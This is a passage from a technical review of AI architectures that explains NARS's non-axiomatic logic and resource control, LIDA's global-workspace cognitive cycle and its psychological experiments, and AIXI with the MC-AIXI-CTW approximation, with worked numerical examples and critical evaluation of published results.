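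Adding evidence makes sense only if the evidence is independent. If the second observer had seen one of the same four swans, revision would count that swan twice. Each belief therefore has a stamp that lists the inputs it came from, and NARS does not combine beliefs whose stamps overlap. The stamps have a maximum length, so the check can fail for a belief that rests on many inputs. Wang accepts this as a consequence of limited memory.

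When a question asks for a choice, such as which of two ponds is more likely to have white swans, NARS compares the candidates' expectations, *e* = *c*(*f* − ½) + ½. A pond where three of the four swans seen were white scores 0.70, and a pond where the only swan seen was white scores 0.75, so NARS would choose the pond with a single sighting.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Deduction multiplies. From *S* → *M* and *M* → *P*, NARS derives *S* → *P* with

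*f* = *f*₁*f*₂

*c* = *f*₁*f*₂*c*₁*c*₂

In the music college from the PLN example, 80 per cent of students play an instrument and 90 per cent of players read music. If both statements have a confidence of 0.9, NARS gives the conclusion that the students read music a frequency of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and a confidence of 0.72 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.58. PLN's answer was 0.75 because it added 0.03 for students who sing. NARS leaves the singers out, so it doesn't need an estimate of how common musicians are in the whole population, which PLN had trouble defining.

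The drawback is that the frequency is calculated as if none of the singers could read music. The error is worse for the football crowd in which 10 per cent play. NARS gives a frequency of 0.09, although 30 per cent of all people in that example read music. But the confidence is only 0.07, equivalent to less than a tenth of one observation, so almost any direct evidence about the crowd would outweigh it.

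Induction and abduction use the same kinds of statement in a different arrangement. In Wang's example, each premise has the truth value (1.0, 0.9):

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Robins are birds; Tweety is a robin | Tweety is a bird | (1.0, 0.81) |
| Induction | Tweety is yellow; Tweety is a robin | Robins are yellow | (1.0, 0.45) |
| Abduction | Goldfinches are yellow; Tweety is yellow | Tweety is a goldfinch | (1.0, 0.45) |

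The inductive conclusion has low confidence because Tweety is at most one piece of evidence about robins. If the premises are *M* → *P* and *M* → *S*, the conclusion *S* → *P* has the same frequency as the first premise, and the amount of evidence is *f*₂*c*₁*c*₂. Here that is 0.81, so the confidence is 0.81/1.81 = 0.45. With *k* at 1, the confidence from a single induction is always below 0.5, however good the premises. Ten yellow robins would supply 8.1 pieces of evidence, and revision would raise the confidence to 0.89. NARS learns by combining weak conclusions like these and has no separate learning algorithm.

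Abduction weighs evidence in a similar way, but here its conclusion is wrong, since Tweety is a robin. The rule uses only its two premises, so the system will correct the error only if a later step introduces information that contradicts it.

NARS can revise even the facts a user types in. If it receives input from another source that Tweety is not an animal, with a truth value of (0.0, 0.9), the frequency of "Tweety is an animal" falls from 1.0 to 0.23. Further steps slightly lower the frequencies of the premises behind that belief, and "robins are birds" ends up at 0.96.

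Higher layers of the logic extend the same approach to sets and relations, statements about other statements, variables, time, and finally goals and actions. A plan is then a belief that a certain action in a certain situation leads to a certain result, and it has a frequency and confidence like any other belief.

### Deciding what to work on

The logic defines which steps are valid, and a separate control system chooses which one to take. NARS groups its memory into concepts. The concept "robin" holds every belief and task that mentions robins. A task can be a new statement to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve.

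In each cycle the program picks a concept, then a task and a belief inside it, and applies whichever rules fit the pair. The task and belief share a term, so the program never combines unrelated facts, such as one about robins and one about tax. It puts the conclusions back into memory as new tasks and adjusts the priorities of everything it used. OpenNARS keeps concepts and tasks in "bags" and draws from them at random, with better odds for items of higher priority. When a bag is full, the program removes the item with the lowest priority.

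NARS therefore has no fixed procedure for answering a question, and no answer is final. Asked whether Tweety can fly, it might first use the mistaken guess that Tweety is a goldfinch and answer yes with a confidence of 0.40. If it later reasons from what it knows about robins and birds, it can replace that answer with a yes at 0.73. A user in a hurry can take the early answer. NARS may follow a different line of reasoning if asked the same question on another day, because its priorities will have changed.

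This arrangement avoids the combinatorial explosion that OpenCog's attention system was meant to control, but it can easily miss the one premise it needs. For example, the belief NARS needs might have a priority of 0.05 and share a concept with 200 others that average 0.5. If the odds are proportional to priority, each draw has about one chance in 2,000 of finding that belief, and 1,000 draws will miss it about 60 per cent of the time. A problem that needs several such beliefs in the right order is much harder.

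The system may also have deleted the belief. OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a newer version, ranks concepts by a usefulness score calculated from the number of uses divided by the time since the last use. A concept that the system has used ten times, but not in the last 99 steps, scores 0.09. A trivial concept that has just appeared scores 0.50, so ONA will delete the older one first.

Wang's theory allows for these failures. *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang 2025) describes intelligence as "relative rationality", meaning that a conclusion is rational if it is the best the system can find with its current knowledge and resources. People also forget things and overlook the obvious. But this standard sets no minimum level of performance and does not show which priorities are good. In January 2025, Wang still listed the control mechanism among the main subjects of development.

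The other weak point is perception. NARS reasons about statements, so a camera image has to be translated into Narsese first. A neural network finds and labels the objects, and a hand-written encoder produces statements about their types, properties and positions. If the encoder has no term for "wet", NARS can't infer that the floor is slippery. In 2006 Wang regarded vision and natural language as optional additions, because he thought a mind could have quite different senses from ours. That may be right as a matter of definition, but it left the project dependent on other people's learned systems for most practical uses.

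### From OpenNARS to ONA

OpenNARS, the main research version, is open-source and written in Java. Hammer and Lofthouse introduced ONA in *OpenNARS for Applications* (2020) because the older code had become hard to maintain and some of its ideas were incomplete. ONA replaces the random draws for its main stream of events with a fixed-size queue and always takes the highest-priority events.

The system sets a new conclusion's priority by multiplying the priority of the event that led to it by factors for relevance, strength of evidence and simplicity. These factors are normally below 1, so priority falls at each step. This lets the system recover from a busy period and attend to new input, but it also gives the conclusions of long arguments low priority. If priority starts at 1 and halves at each step, the conclusion of a ten-step argument enters the queue at about 0.001.

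ONA also separates reasoning about actions and time from reasoning about categories, because Hammer and Lofthouse found handling them together too complicated. Both kinds of reasoning still use Wang's logic, but separating them is a step away from a mind with only one mechanism.

They tried ONA on several small tasks with the same settings throughout:

- ONA had to loosen a screw without a screwdriver, given facts about various objects. It consistently found the solution, which was to melt a toothbrush and reshape it, within 30 inference steps. The older OpenNARS often needed 100,000 or more.
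- A neural network described drawn shapes to ONA, which then answered questions such as what was to the left of the unfilled circle. It got 80 per cent right within 50 steps.
- After watching a user operate two switches, ONA operated a third by itself.
- In a 24-hour game of Pong, it hit the ball 156.6 times for every miss, against 2.5 for OpenNARS. The games were not identical, but ONA's had a faster ball and one more action to choose from.

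These are large improvements on OpenNARS, but they don't show how ONA compares with anybody else's software. The practical projects are also hard to assess because NARS was one of several components. In work with Cisco, OpenNARS identified jaywalkers by reasoning about the output of street cameras. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) presents a Cisco system as the first to use NARS for visual reasoning in real time. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022) describes a project with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which NARS receives the type, position, speed and direction of vehicles and sends warnings to first responders.

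### Tests against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the obvious alternative for tasks like Pong. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually favours the actions that lead to reward. *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (Beikmohammadi and Magnússon, 2023) tested ONA against tabular Q-learning, an elementary method that keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every situation. Each program had ten runs of 100,000 steps on each task.

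Q-learning did better at walking along a cliff edge, driving a taxi, and playing the game Flappy Bird. ONA did better at crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, on both a small and a large map. Its advantage was clearest on slippery ice, where the walker moved in the intended direction only a third of the time and Q-learning did not succeed reliably.

The slippery lake illustrates well what evidence counts can do, but Q-learning was handicapped by its settings. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon used the same settings for every task, including a learning rate of 0.7, so the latest outcome made up 70 per cent of each new estimate. This is a poor choice when most outcomes are accidents. They acknowledge that other settings might have helped, but argue that a general system shouldn't need them. ONA was handicapped too, because it received a signal only when it completed a task. It never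 learned of any other reward or penalty, which may partly explain its results on the cliff and in the taxi.

*Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) tested adaptation more directly, which suits Wang's definition better. ONA and four reinforcement learners, three of them more advanced than tabular Q-learning, learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The experimenters then swapped the left and right controls and, once a program had relearned the task, swapped them back.

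All five did much worse after the first swap. Eberding and colleagues report that only ONA performed about as well in the last phase as in the first, which suggests that it had kept its original knowledge while learning the opposite. This is the best experimental result for NARS, but they also report that two of the reinforcement learners reached the target faster after every swap, so the ranking depends on whether one compares performance or relearning time.

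ONA also had only five runs, where most of the others had 30, and it had an extra action, leaving the cart alone. It could not handle continuous measurements, so the experimenters divided each one into four ranges, with narrow ranges near the balance point. This puts some of the designers' knowledge into the program, as the experimenters say of the Q-learner, which needed similar help.

A more recent series of experiments borrows its tasks from animal psychology. In *Machine Psychology*, ONA started with no knowledge of the correct responses and had to learn which of two stimuli to choose, then adapt when the conditions changed, and then let a third stimulus determine the choice. *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system* describes one trial. Blue is on the left and green on the right, ONA happens to select the right, and the goal event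 follows. From this it derives the rule that selecting the right when green is there leads to the goal, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.19. *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding* reviews the series, which goes on to learned relations between symbols. These experiments show that the logic can learn from consequences with very little data in worlds with a handful of coloured stimuli.

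### NARS and language models in 2026

Wang's theory has been stable for a long time. He published a second edition of his book *Non-Axiomatic Logic* in 2025 and *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation*, in Chinese, in 2026. Much of the new work around NARS tries to make it easier to use. *DriftScript* (2026) argues that the difficulty of Narsese has kept NARS from spreading beyond a small group of specialists, and offers a programming language that is easier to read.

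Language models offer another way to use NARS, because they can translate English into its formal language. NARS-GPT, by Peter Isaev and Patrick Hammer, let people talk to NARS through a GPT model and gave the combined system a lasting memory. *PCRLLM* (2025) instead makes a language model's reasoning follow Wang's logic step by step. One advantage is that the revision rule can merge answers from different models, whose estimates of how likely something is seldom match.

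*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, April 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 reasoning problems for this kind of translation. In one problem, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and anyone who does both is artistic. The question is whether Jasiah is not innovative. The right answer is "uncertain", since nothing connects these facts to being innovative. Other problems have the answer "true" or "false", and the hardest need six to nine steps.

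Each problem comes with a version in standard formal logic, which a compiler turns into Narsese. ONA reads the Narsese, runs for 20 cycles and then receives the question. A frequency of at least 0.50 counts as true, 0.05 or less as false, and anything in between as uncertain. No answer also counts as uncertain.

Gabriel and Wang kept only the problems on which ONA gave the right answer, so ONA necessarily scores 100 per cent on their own translations. The benchmark therefore measures whether another system, such as a language model, can turn English into a program that leads ONA to the right answer, rather than how well NARS reasons.

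The scoring has gaps even for that purpose. A garbled translation that produces no answer is marked correct whenever the right answer is "uncertain", although Gabriel and Wang recommend also reporting how often programs run successfully. The labels don't reflect confidence, so a conclusion with almost no evidence behind it can count as true. The compiler also changes the meaning of some sentences. For example, it turns "if *A*, then *B* or *C*" into two rules, "if *A*, then *B*" and "if *A*, then *C*".

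Gabriel and Wang trained a small language model, Microsoft's Phi-2, on the problems. It predicts the label directly from the English without writing any Narsese, so the experiment does not yet test the idea behind the benchmark. They call the model's behaviour encouraging but give no accuracy figure.

### Why Wang thinks trained models have a different goal

Wang's main objection, set out in 2021, applies to machine learning in general. A training algorithm uses data to produce a function that turns inputs into outputs. A language model is one such function, which takes in a text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Wang regards the function as a skill, however impressive, and intelligence as the ability to acquire skills. People keep learning as they work, whereas a model's learning usually ends before it is put to use. Wang takes the field's many special names, such as transfer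 learning and lifelong learning, as a sign that these abilities have to be added to machine learning with special effort, when in people they occur together.

This difference in design is real but smaller than it looks. A language model can follow a rule that appears for the first time in its prompt, even though its weights stay the same. NARS also has a fixed part, since experience changes its beliefs and priorities but never its inference rules or truth functions. In both systems a fixed part processes a changing part, and the question is how much the changing part can achieve.

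That question is partly about results. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger part in the definition, as it does when we call an animal or a human expert intelligent. Wang's own test from 2006 supports this, since what a system can learn to do shows in what it ends up doing. NARS has learned to play Pong, cross a frozen lake and balance a pole, mostly from little data and sometimes better than simple rivals, but the strongest general systems of December 2026 do not use it.

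## LIDA: a repeating cycle of perception, attention and action

Stan Franklin's LIDA grew out of the Intelligent Distribution Agent (IDA), a program that found new posts for US Navy sailors finishing a tour of duty. Franklin's Cognitive Computing Research Group (CCRG) at the University of Memphis built IDA with money from two Navy research offices. According to CCRG's *Current Projects*, IDA read sailors' e-mails, assessed which jobs suited them, and negotiated with them, taking into account their preferences and Navy policy.

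IDA had two simpler predecessors. Virtual Mattie collected details of university seminars by e-mail, and people could write to it in their own words. It wrote the weekly announcement and sent it to a mailing list that it kept up to date. Its successor, CMattie, did the same job and was the group's first attempt to build an agent based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness, which IDA and LIDA also use.

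In *A Cognitive Science Based Machine Learning Architecture* (2006), D'Mello, Franklin and colleagues wrote that IDA performed all the specific personnel tasks of a human. The claim covers the range of IDA's work but does not establish how good its choices were or how much the Navy relied on it. IDA's developers had written its knowledge by hand for this one job.

LIDA, or Learning IDA, was supposed to remove that limit. D'Mello and colleagues argued that writing an agent's knowledge by hand becomes daunting as its world gets more complex, so the agent should have a period of rapid learning, like a childhood. They thought the machine learning of the time could not provide this, because it often needed large and accurate training sets, learned one task at a time and transferred little to new tasks. They advised anyone who wanted smart software to "copy it after humans", because people learn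 much better.

### Baars's global workspace

Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. It describes the brain as many specialised processes that run at the same time, mostly unconsciously and with little access to one another. Information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for the global workspace and the brain broadcasts it to all these processes. Baars compares this to a theatre, with a small bright spot on the stage and an audience of experts in the dark.

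The broadcast is useful because a process that detects a problem often cannot solve it. For instance, the part of the brain that recognises the smell of gas does not store where the valve is or whom to phone. If every process receives the information, any that can help can respond.

In LIDA, "conscious" means only that information has been broadcast in this way. Franklin's group did not claim that a program with a global workspace feels anything.

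### One cycle, step by step

LIDA runs one cycle repeatedly. Small independent programs called codelets, each with one job, carry out much of the processing. Suppose LIDA controls a kitchen robot, and the toast starts to burn while the radio is on.

First, the robot perceives the smoke. Feature detectors register a grey haze and pass activation, a number that represents current relevance, to the "smoke" node in perceptual memory. When the node's activation passes a threshold, LIDA copies the node into the workspace, a preconscious working memory. The contents of the workspace then cue a memory of last Tuesday's burnt toast, and a structure-building codelet links the smoke to the toaster. The robot now has a model of its situation, which also includes the radio, the table and many other things.

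Attention codelets then search the workspace, each for its own kind of content, and form coalitions that compete to be broadcast. A codelet that looks for danger gathers the smoke, the toaster and the memory of last Tuesday into one coalition, while another codelet forms a coalition around the weather forecast on the radio. A coalition's activation depends mainly on how active its contents are, how well they match what the codelet is looking for, and how useful that codelet has been before. If the smoke coalition has an activation of 0.8 and the forecast coalition 0.5, LIDA broadcasts the smoke coalition to all its modules. If no coalition is strong enough to trigger a broadcast, a timer eventually triggers one.

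The broadcast reaches procedural memory, which stores schemes. Each scheme has a context, an action and an expected result. One might be "if the toaster is smoking, pull out the plug, and the smoke will stop", and another might have opening a window as its action. The action selection module chooses one scheme, and sensory-motor memory supplies the movements. An expectation codelet then checks whether the smoke stops and, if it does not, tries to bring the failure to consciousness in a later cycle.

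Franklin's group thought that human cognition consists of such cycles, which can overlap as long as the broadcasts come one at a time. Planning and reasoning would take many cycles. For deliberate choices, the group adapted an account by William James, in which a person thinks of drinking orange juice, then of an objection, that it is too sweet, and then of a reason in favor, that it is nutritious. In LIDA, each of these thoughts would come from an attention codelet that wins a broadcast. To prevent endless deliberation, LIDA weakens a proposal each time it comes up.

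### The kinds of learning

The broadcast also determines what LIDA learns. D'Mello and colleagues described three kinds of learning, and the group later added others, including attentional learning:

- **Perceptual learning** adds or strengthens nodes for objects, categories and relations. If a codelet notices a group of features that belong to no known object and wins the broadcast, LIDA creates a node for a new object. If a codelet notices that two items have several features in common, LIDA creates a category for them.
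- **Episodic learning** stores what happened, where and when.
- **Procedural learning** adds new actions and sequences of actions, and strengthens existing schemes.
- **Attentional learning** adjusts which attention codelets have the most influence.

LIDA stores new items on slight evidence and lets them decay if nothing reinforces them. Emotional arousal is supposed to increase learning, up to a point.

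LIDA's design rests on the premise that conscious awareness is sufficient for learning. D'Mello and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment in which people saw 10,000 pictures for five seconds each and later recognised 96 per cent of them, without having tried to memorise them. This is good evidence about people, but they already have excellent vision and a lifetime of concepts. LIDA's rule for new categories needs useful features, and the experiment does not show how to extract them from a camera image.

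### How long a cycle takes

To test LIDA as a theory of the mind, the group built agents that took part in psychological experiments and compared their results with people's. They first needed to know how long a human cycle lasts. Madl, Baars and Franklin estimated this in *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (2011), using recordings of brain activity and experiments that briefly disrupted it. They concluded that people recognise a simple stimulus within 80 to 100 milliseconds (ms) and that the conscious broadcast starts 200 to 280 ms after the stimulus appears. Selecting an action takes another 60 to 110 ms, so the whole cycle takes 260 to 390 ms.

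Madl and colleagues derived some of these figures indirectly. In one experiment, brain activity reflected the effect of attention at 220 ms and a person's decision at 300 ms, and they took the 80 ms difference as the time needed to select an action. They call their ranges working estimates, and the group's other publications give different ones. Franklin gives 300 to 600 ms in *The Mind According to LIDA*, and Kronsted, Kugele and colleagues (2022) give 200 to 500 ms in *Embodied Intelligence*.

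The first agent had to press a button when a light turned green. Over 30 trials it took 283 ms on average, compared with about 200 ms for people. Madl and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people preparing to move before the light changes, which the agent could not do.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because the group had set the agent's timing to match the human estimates:

| Timing parameter | Value | Where it came from |
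|---|---|---|
| Sampling the environment | 20 ms | Set for this task |
| Running feature detectors | 30 ms | Response times of neurons in the visual cortex |
| Running attention codelets | 200 ms | Estimated start of conscious processing |
| Longest wait before an automatic broadcast | 200 ms | The same estimate |
| Retrieving and selecting actions | 110 ms | Upper estimate for action selection |

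These settings more or less guaranteed a reaction time of a few hundred milliseconds. Madl and colleagues acknowledge that consistent results do not prove their timings correct, and they present the adjustment as a prerequisite for more complex agents. A stronger test would be to check whether one set of parameters works for many different experiments.

### Flickering lines and missed pictures

The second experiment, which the psychologist D. A. Allport first ran in the 1960s, tests whether consciousness comes in separate moments. A line jumps upwards through 12 positions on a screen, which then stays blank for an equal time before the line starts again. At high speed, people stop seeing movement and see 12 lines flickering together. If conscious moments were completely separate, the movement should disappear both when the whole cycle fits into a single moment and when the cycle is twice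 as long, so that moments full of lines alternate with blank ones. People who start slow and speed up should therefore stop adjusting the speed at about twice the cycle time of people who start fast and slow down.

Allport found nothing like that, and took it as evidence against separate moments. LIDA's broadcasts are separate, but important contents can persist from one to the next, much as an old television screen retains some of the previous image. The agent therefore had just one threshold for each display. These are the cycle times, in milliseconds, at which movement disappeared:

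| Display | People, speeding up | People, slowing down | Agent, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the blank period | 95.5 | 81.4 | 96 |
| Without it | 86.2 | 70.7 | 84 |

The agent's figure was within about 2 ms of the figure for people who were speeding up, but 13 to 15 ms too high for people who were slowing down. Madl and colleagues regard the difference between directions as insignificant, but it is about the same size for both displays, and the agent does not reproduce it. This is still a better test than the button test, because it compares the model with a result that seemed to contradict it.

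The third experiment concerned the attentional blink. When people watch a rapid series of pictures for two targets, they often miss the second if it comes 200 to 500 ms after the first, but usually see it if it follows immediately. Madl (2011), in *Tuning and Verifying a Psychologically Plausible Cognitive Architecture*, adapted an experiment in which 24 people had each watched 72 series of eight pictures, at 107 ms per picture. The agent looked for cars and aeroplanes among pictures of faces. Madl reports that its accuracy was comparable to people's and, like theirs, dropped when the second target came 213 ms after the first and recovered by 427 ms.

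In LIDA's explanation, the first target causes a brief surge of attention and then a lull. A second target that arrives in the lull forms a weak coalition, so a coalition of irrelevant pictures that started to form earlier is broadcast instead. The lull comes from neural data rather than from the architecture. Madl and Franklin explain in *A LIDA-based Model of the Attentional Blink* that they obtained the attention curve by interpolating recordings from monkey neurons, in a brain region that other researchers had already proposed as a cause of the blink. They also added random noise. The simulation shows that a lull of this shape, combined with competition for the workspace, can produce a blink, but it gives less support to the rest of LIDA. Madl lists ten known findings about the blink that the model can explain in principle, but the agent simulated only the basic effect.

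A fourth agent responded to a target that appeared on the left or right after a coloured cue. Both the agent and people took about 360 ms on average when the cue had been on the same side as the target, and about 380 ms when it had been on the opposite side.

### The model on paper and the running code

Franklin's group distinguished between the conceptual LIDA model, a theory of everything a mind does between sensing and acting, and the computational one, which was software. The theory was always far ahead. In 2011 Madl and colleagues described the software framework as "almost completely implemented", which is fair only if it refers to basic versions of the modules in the cycle. By 2014 the group had implemented and tested only a small part of the conceptual model:

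| Part of the model | State in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Workspace, competition, broadcast and basic action selection | Running |
| Episodic memory and learning | Running, but not tested against human data |
| Procedural learning | In older IDA software, not yet in the LIDA framework |
| Perceptual learning | In progress |
| Learning new codelets | Planned |
| Emotions as motives | Theory only |
| Deliberation and reasoning over many cycles | Not implemented |
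| Monitoring its own thinking | Not implemented in LIDA |
| Language | No model |

The framework was a Java toolkit that provided default versions of most modules, ran many small processes in parallel, and displayed an agent's internal activity. The developer had to supply the senses and movements for each new setting, and described the rest of the agent in a text file. To add a behaviour, for example, the developer wrote an entry giving the behaviour's context, action, expected result and starting activation. The framework made agents much quicker to build, but a person still had to supply their knowledge. CCRG's *Current Projects* counted four agents built with the framework.

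### Why the experiments did not lead to general competence

The group saw LIDA as a route to general intelligence as well as a theory of the mind. D'Mello and colleagues argued that general intelligence could be built from specialised modules, partly because brains have them. In one experiment they cite, rats learned which arms of a maze contained food and remembered which they had already emptied. Rats without a working hippocampus could still do the first but not the second, which suggests two separate memory systems.

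Matching human data did little to advance this second aim. The attentional blink, for instance, is a human weakness that a simple program would avoid by checking every picture in turn.

The experiments also required little of the architecture. In the button task, the global workspace only ever held one coalition and only one action was applicable, so the agent never had to choose between coalitions or between actions. In the blink task, two coalitions competed, but Madl had specified in advance what the attention codelets should look for and which buttons the agent could press. Madl notes that LIDA could in theory learn such instructions, but that no software for learning a task existed.

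This matters most for generality, because the competition can choose the most important content in the workspace but cannot supply missing knowledge. For the kitchen robot, somebody would have to provide the smoke detector, the codelet that looks for danger and the scheme for pulling out the plug, then do the same for spilt milk, a crying child and everything else that happens in a kitchen. Learning was supposed to take over this work, but most of LIDA's learning was unfinished. IDA had managed a real job because its developers had supplied the knowledge for it.

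The experiments tested LIDA's timing and attention mechanism, but its generality depended mainly on parts that did not yet exist, so the results are not evidence that a complete LIDA would have failed. Madl recognised that much wider evidence was needed and suggested the "Cognitive Decathlon", a set of tests on which researchers could compare children with an agent in a physical or simulated body.

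### The group's later work

The group tried several ways to make LIDA more practical. One was Vector LIDA, which replaced the graph of nodes and links with long lists of numbers, so that similar things would have similar representations. Another was MAX, a medical agent meant to suggest diagnoses, discuss them with doctors in ordinary language, and learn from the medical literature. These plans were ambitious because LIDA had no model of language.

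Kugele's doctoral dissertation, *Embodied, Simulation-Based Cognition* (2023), contains the most substantial late version of LIDA. It combines LIDA's modules with variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress an image into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the image from them. LIDA can use the compression to recognise things and the rebuilding to imagine them. One of Kugele's agents learns which of several slot machines pays best, and another does mental rotation, turning an imagined shape to compare it with another shape. The dissertation fills some of the gaps in perceptual and procedural learning, partly by replacing hand-made perception with learned representations.

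Franklin, born in 1931, died in 2023. Kugele dedicated the dissertation partly to his memory and mentions that another academic joined the examining committee at the last moment when Franklin's health failed. The newest entries in CCRG's *Papers* also date from 2023. Most of the group's work in its last few years was theoretical, on subjects such as the self, the body and long-term intentions. Daqi Dong, a former member, had a different emphasis and published two papers in 2023 on enabling an agent to describe its conscious contents to others.

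None of the leading AI systems of December 2026 descends from LIDA. Baars's theory has had a wider influence than LIDA, and some designers of language-model agents have included a global workspace in their systems without using Franklin's software.

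## AIXI and the programs that approximate it

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, his definition of an ideal agent, in 2000. Unlike Wang, who assumed that a mind is always short of knowledge and time, Hutter assumed unlimited computation and expressed what the agent should do in a single equation. Ten years later, Hutter and three colleagues presented a program that approximates AIXI and learns several small games from experience.

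### Actions, rewards and weighted programs

AIXI interacts with its surroundings in cycles, each time taking an action and receiving an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, the action would be a move, the observation would be the position after the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The agent isn't given the rules at the start and has to collect as much reward as it can.

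To choose well, the agent must predict the results of its actions. Hutter took his method of prediction from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data. A program ℓ bits long has a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method discards programs whose output contradicts the data and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

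Suppose an agent has two buttons. It has pressed left, right and left, and received rewards of 0, 1 and 0. A 20-bit program in which right gives a reward of 1 and left gives 0 fits this record. So does a 23-bit program in which the buttons swap after the third press, with the extra bits specifying the swap. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight. If these were the only programs, the expected reward would be 8/9 for pressing right and 1/9 for pressing left, so the agent would press right.

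Solomonoff induction works for any source that a computer could simulate, and *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) explains how strong its guarantee is. If the shortest program that generates a stream of data is *N* bits long, Solomonoff induction makes fewer than *N* wrong predictions and then predicts perfectly. For sources that are partly random, the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up to at most *N* ln 2, however long the stream. For a 1,000-bit program, that limit is 693.

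### The AIXI equation

AIXI combines this kind of prediction with planning. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the agent's choice at time *t* as:

next action = arg max_{aₜ} Σ_{oₜrₜ} … max_{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ_{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} 2^−ℓ(q)

It is easiest to read from the right:

- *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. *q* is a program for it, and ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits.
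- *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, numbered by time step. *m* is how many further steps the agent looks ahead.
- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions, output exactly the observations and rewards so far, followed by one possible future.
- The square brackets contain the total reward in that future.
- The other sums cover everything the environment might do at each step. Each "max" assumes that the agent will then choose its best action, and "arg max" returns the action that begins the best plan.

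AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring. It already gives a high score to an action that would reveal how the environment works if that information is likely to bring more reward within the next *m* steps.

No other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Matija Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that this does not make AIXI the best agent in every individual environment.

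### Why no computer can run it

There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without producing any more output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify the programs that never finish, so a computer can never confirm that it has found every program that fits the data. It can run more programs for longer and add the weights of those that fit. The total rises towards the right value, but the computer can't calculate how far it still has to rise.

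Planning also takes a lot of computation. An agent with 4 actions and 16 possible observations has 64 combinations to consider at each step. Looking eight steps ahead gives 64⁸, or about 280 trillion, possible futures, before counting different rewards.

Hutter devised a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which in each cycle runs all programs shorter than *l* bits for a limited time *t* and picks the best output. With *l* at 100, it would have to run about 10³⁰ programs for each action. A usable agent needed a much smaller set of hypotheses and a way to plan with less computation.

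### Suffix trees in place of programs

The agent that Veness and colleagues built, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces programs with prediction suffix trees. It encodes its whole history as bits, and a suffix tree uses the most recent bits to predict the next one. For example, a tree might predict a 1 with probability 0.1 if the last bit was 1. If the last bit was 0, the prediction might also depend on the bit before it, with a probability of 0.3 if that bit was 1 and 0.5 if it was 0.

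The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a certain pattern, the probability of a 1 next time is

(*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1)

After three ones and a zero, the estimated probability of another one is 3.5/5 = 0.70. With no data it is 0.5, and it never reaches 0 or 1, so a single unexpected bit cannot rule out a tree.

Because the right tree is unknown, the agent uses all trees up to some maximum depth. A tree either stops at once or splits into two shallower trees, so the number of trees of depth up to *D* is the square of the number for *D* − 1, plus one. This gives 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees for depths 1 to 5. The agent used a maximum depth of 96 for most of its tests.

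As in AIXI, simpler hypotheses start with more weight. At depth 2, the tree that ignores the past has a weight of 1/2, and the other four have 1/8 each. A method called context tree weighting (CTW) calculates the weighted average of all the trees' predictions without going through them one by one. It keeps a single full tree, and at each branching point it computes

*P* = ½·*P*(stop here) + ½·*P*(branch after 0)·*P*(branch after 1)

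*P*(stop here) is the probability that the counting rule assigns to all the bits seen at that point. The last two terms come from the same calculation one level down.

For the string 1010101, with a maximum depth of 1 and the first bit used only as context, the mixture contains two trees. One predicts each bit without using the previous bit. The six predicted bits are three zeros and three ones, and this tree gives them a probability of 0.0049. The other tree predicts each bit from the previous one. Because a 0 always follows a 1 and a 1 always follows a 0, it gives the six bits a probability of 0.098, 20 times as high. The two trees started with equal weight, so the second now has 20/21 of the total. The mixture gives a probability of 0.86 that the next bit will be a 0.

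A new bit changes only the counts along one path through the full tree. At depth 4, the program updates five points to get the exact average over all 677 trees, and at depth 96 it updates 97 points. The computation per bit grows in proportion to the depth, although the number of trees roughly squares with every added level.

The agent adds its own actions to the history but doesn't predict them. It keeps a separate set of trees for each bit of an observation or reward, so that it doesn't confuse a bit that describes a wall with one that describes a ghost.

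### Simulated futures in place of full planning

The agent plans by sampling several hundred or thousand possible futures, using the tree mixture to generate the observations and rewards in each. It then takes the action with the highest average total reward.

The simulations concentrate on promising actions. In each situation, the planner picks the action with the highest score:

score = (average reward, scaled from 0 to 1) + *C*·√(ln *T*/*T*ₐ)

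*T* is the number of times the simulations have reached this situation, *T*ₐ is the number of times they have tried this action there, and *C* controls how much the planner experiments. Suppose *C* is 1 and the planner has tried one action 90 times with an average of 0.6 and another 10 times with an average of 0.5. The scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so it tries the second action next. That action has the lower average, but ten trials are too few to rule it out.

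With enough simulations, the averages approach those of a full search. In practice the agent could look only 2 to 12 steps ahead, often too few for the benefits of exploring to appear. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take random actions while learning, which gave up one of AIXI's most attractive features.

### Results on eight small problems

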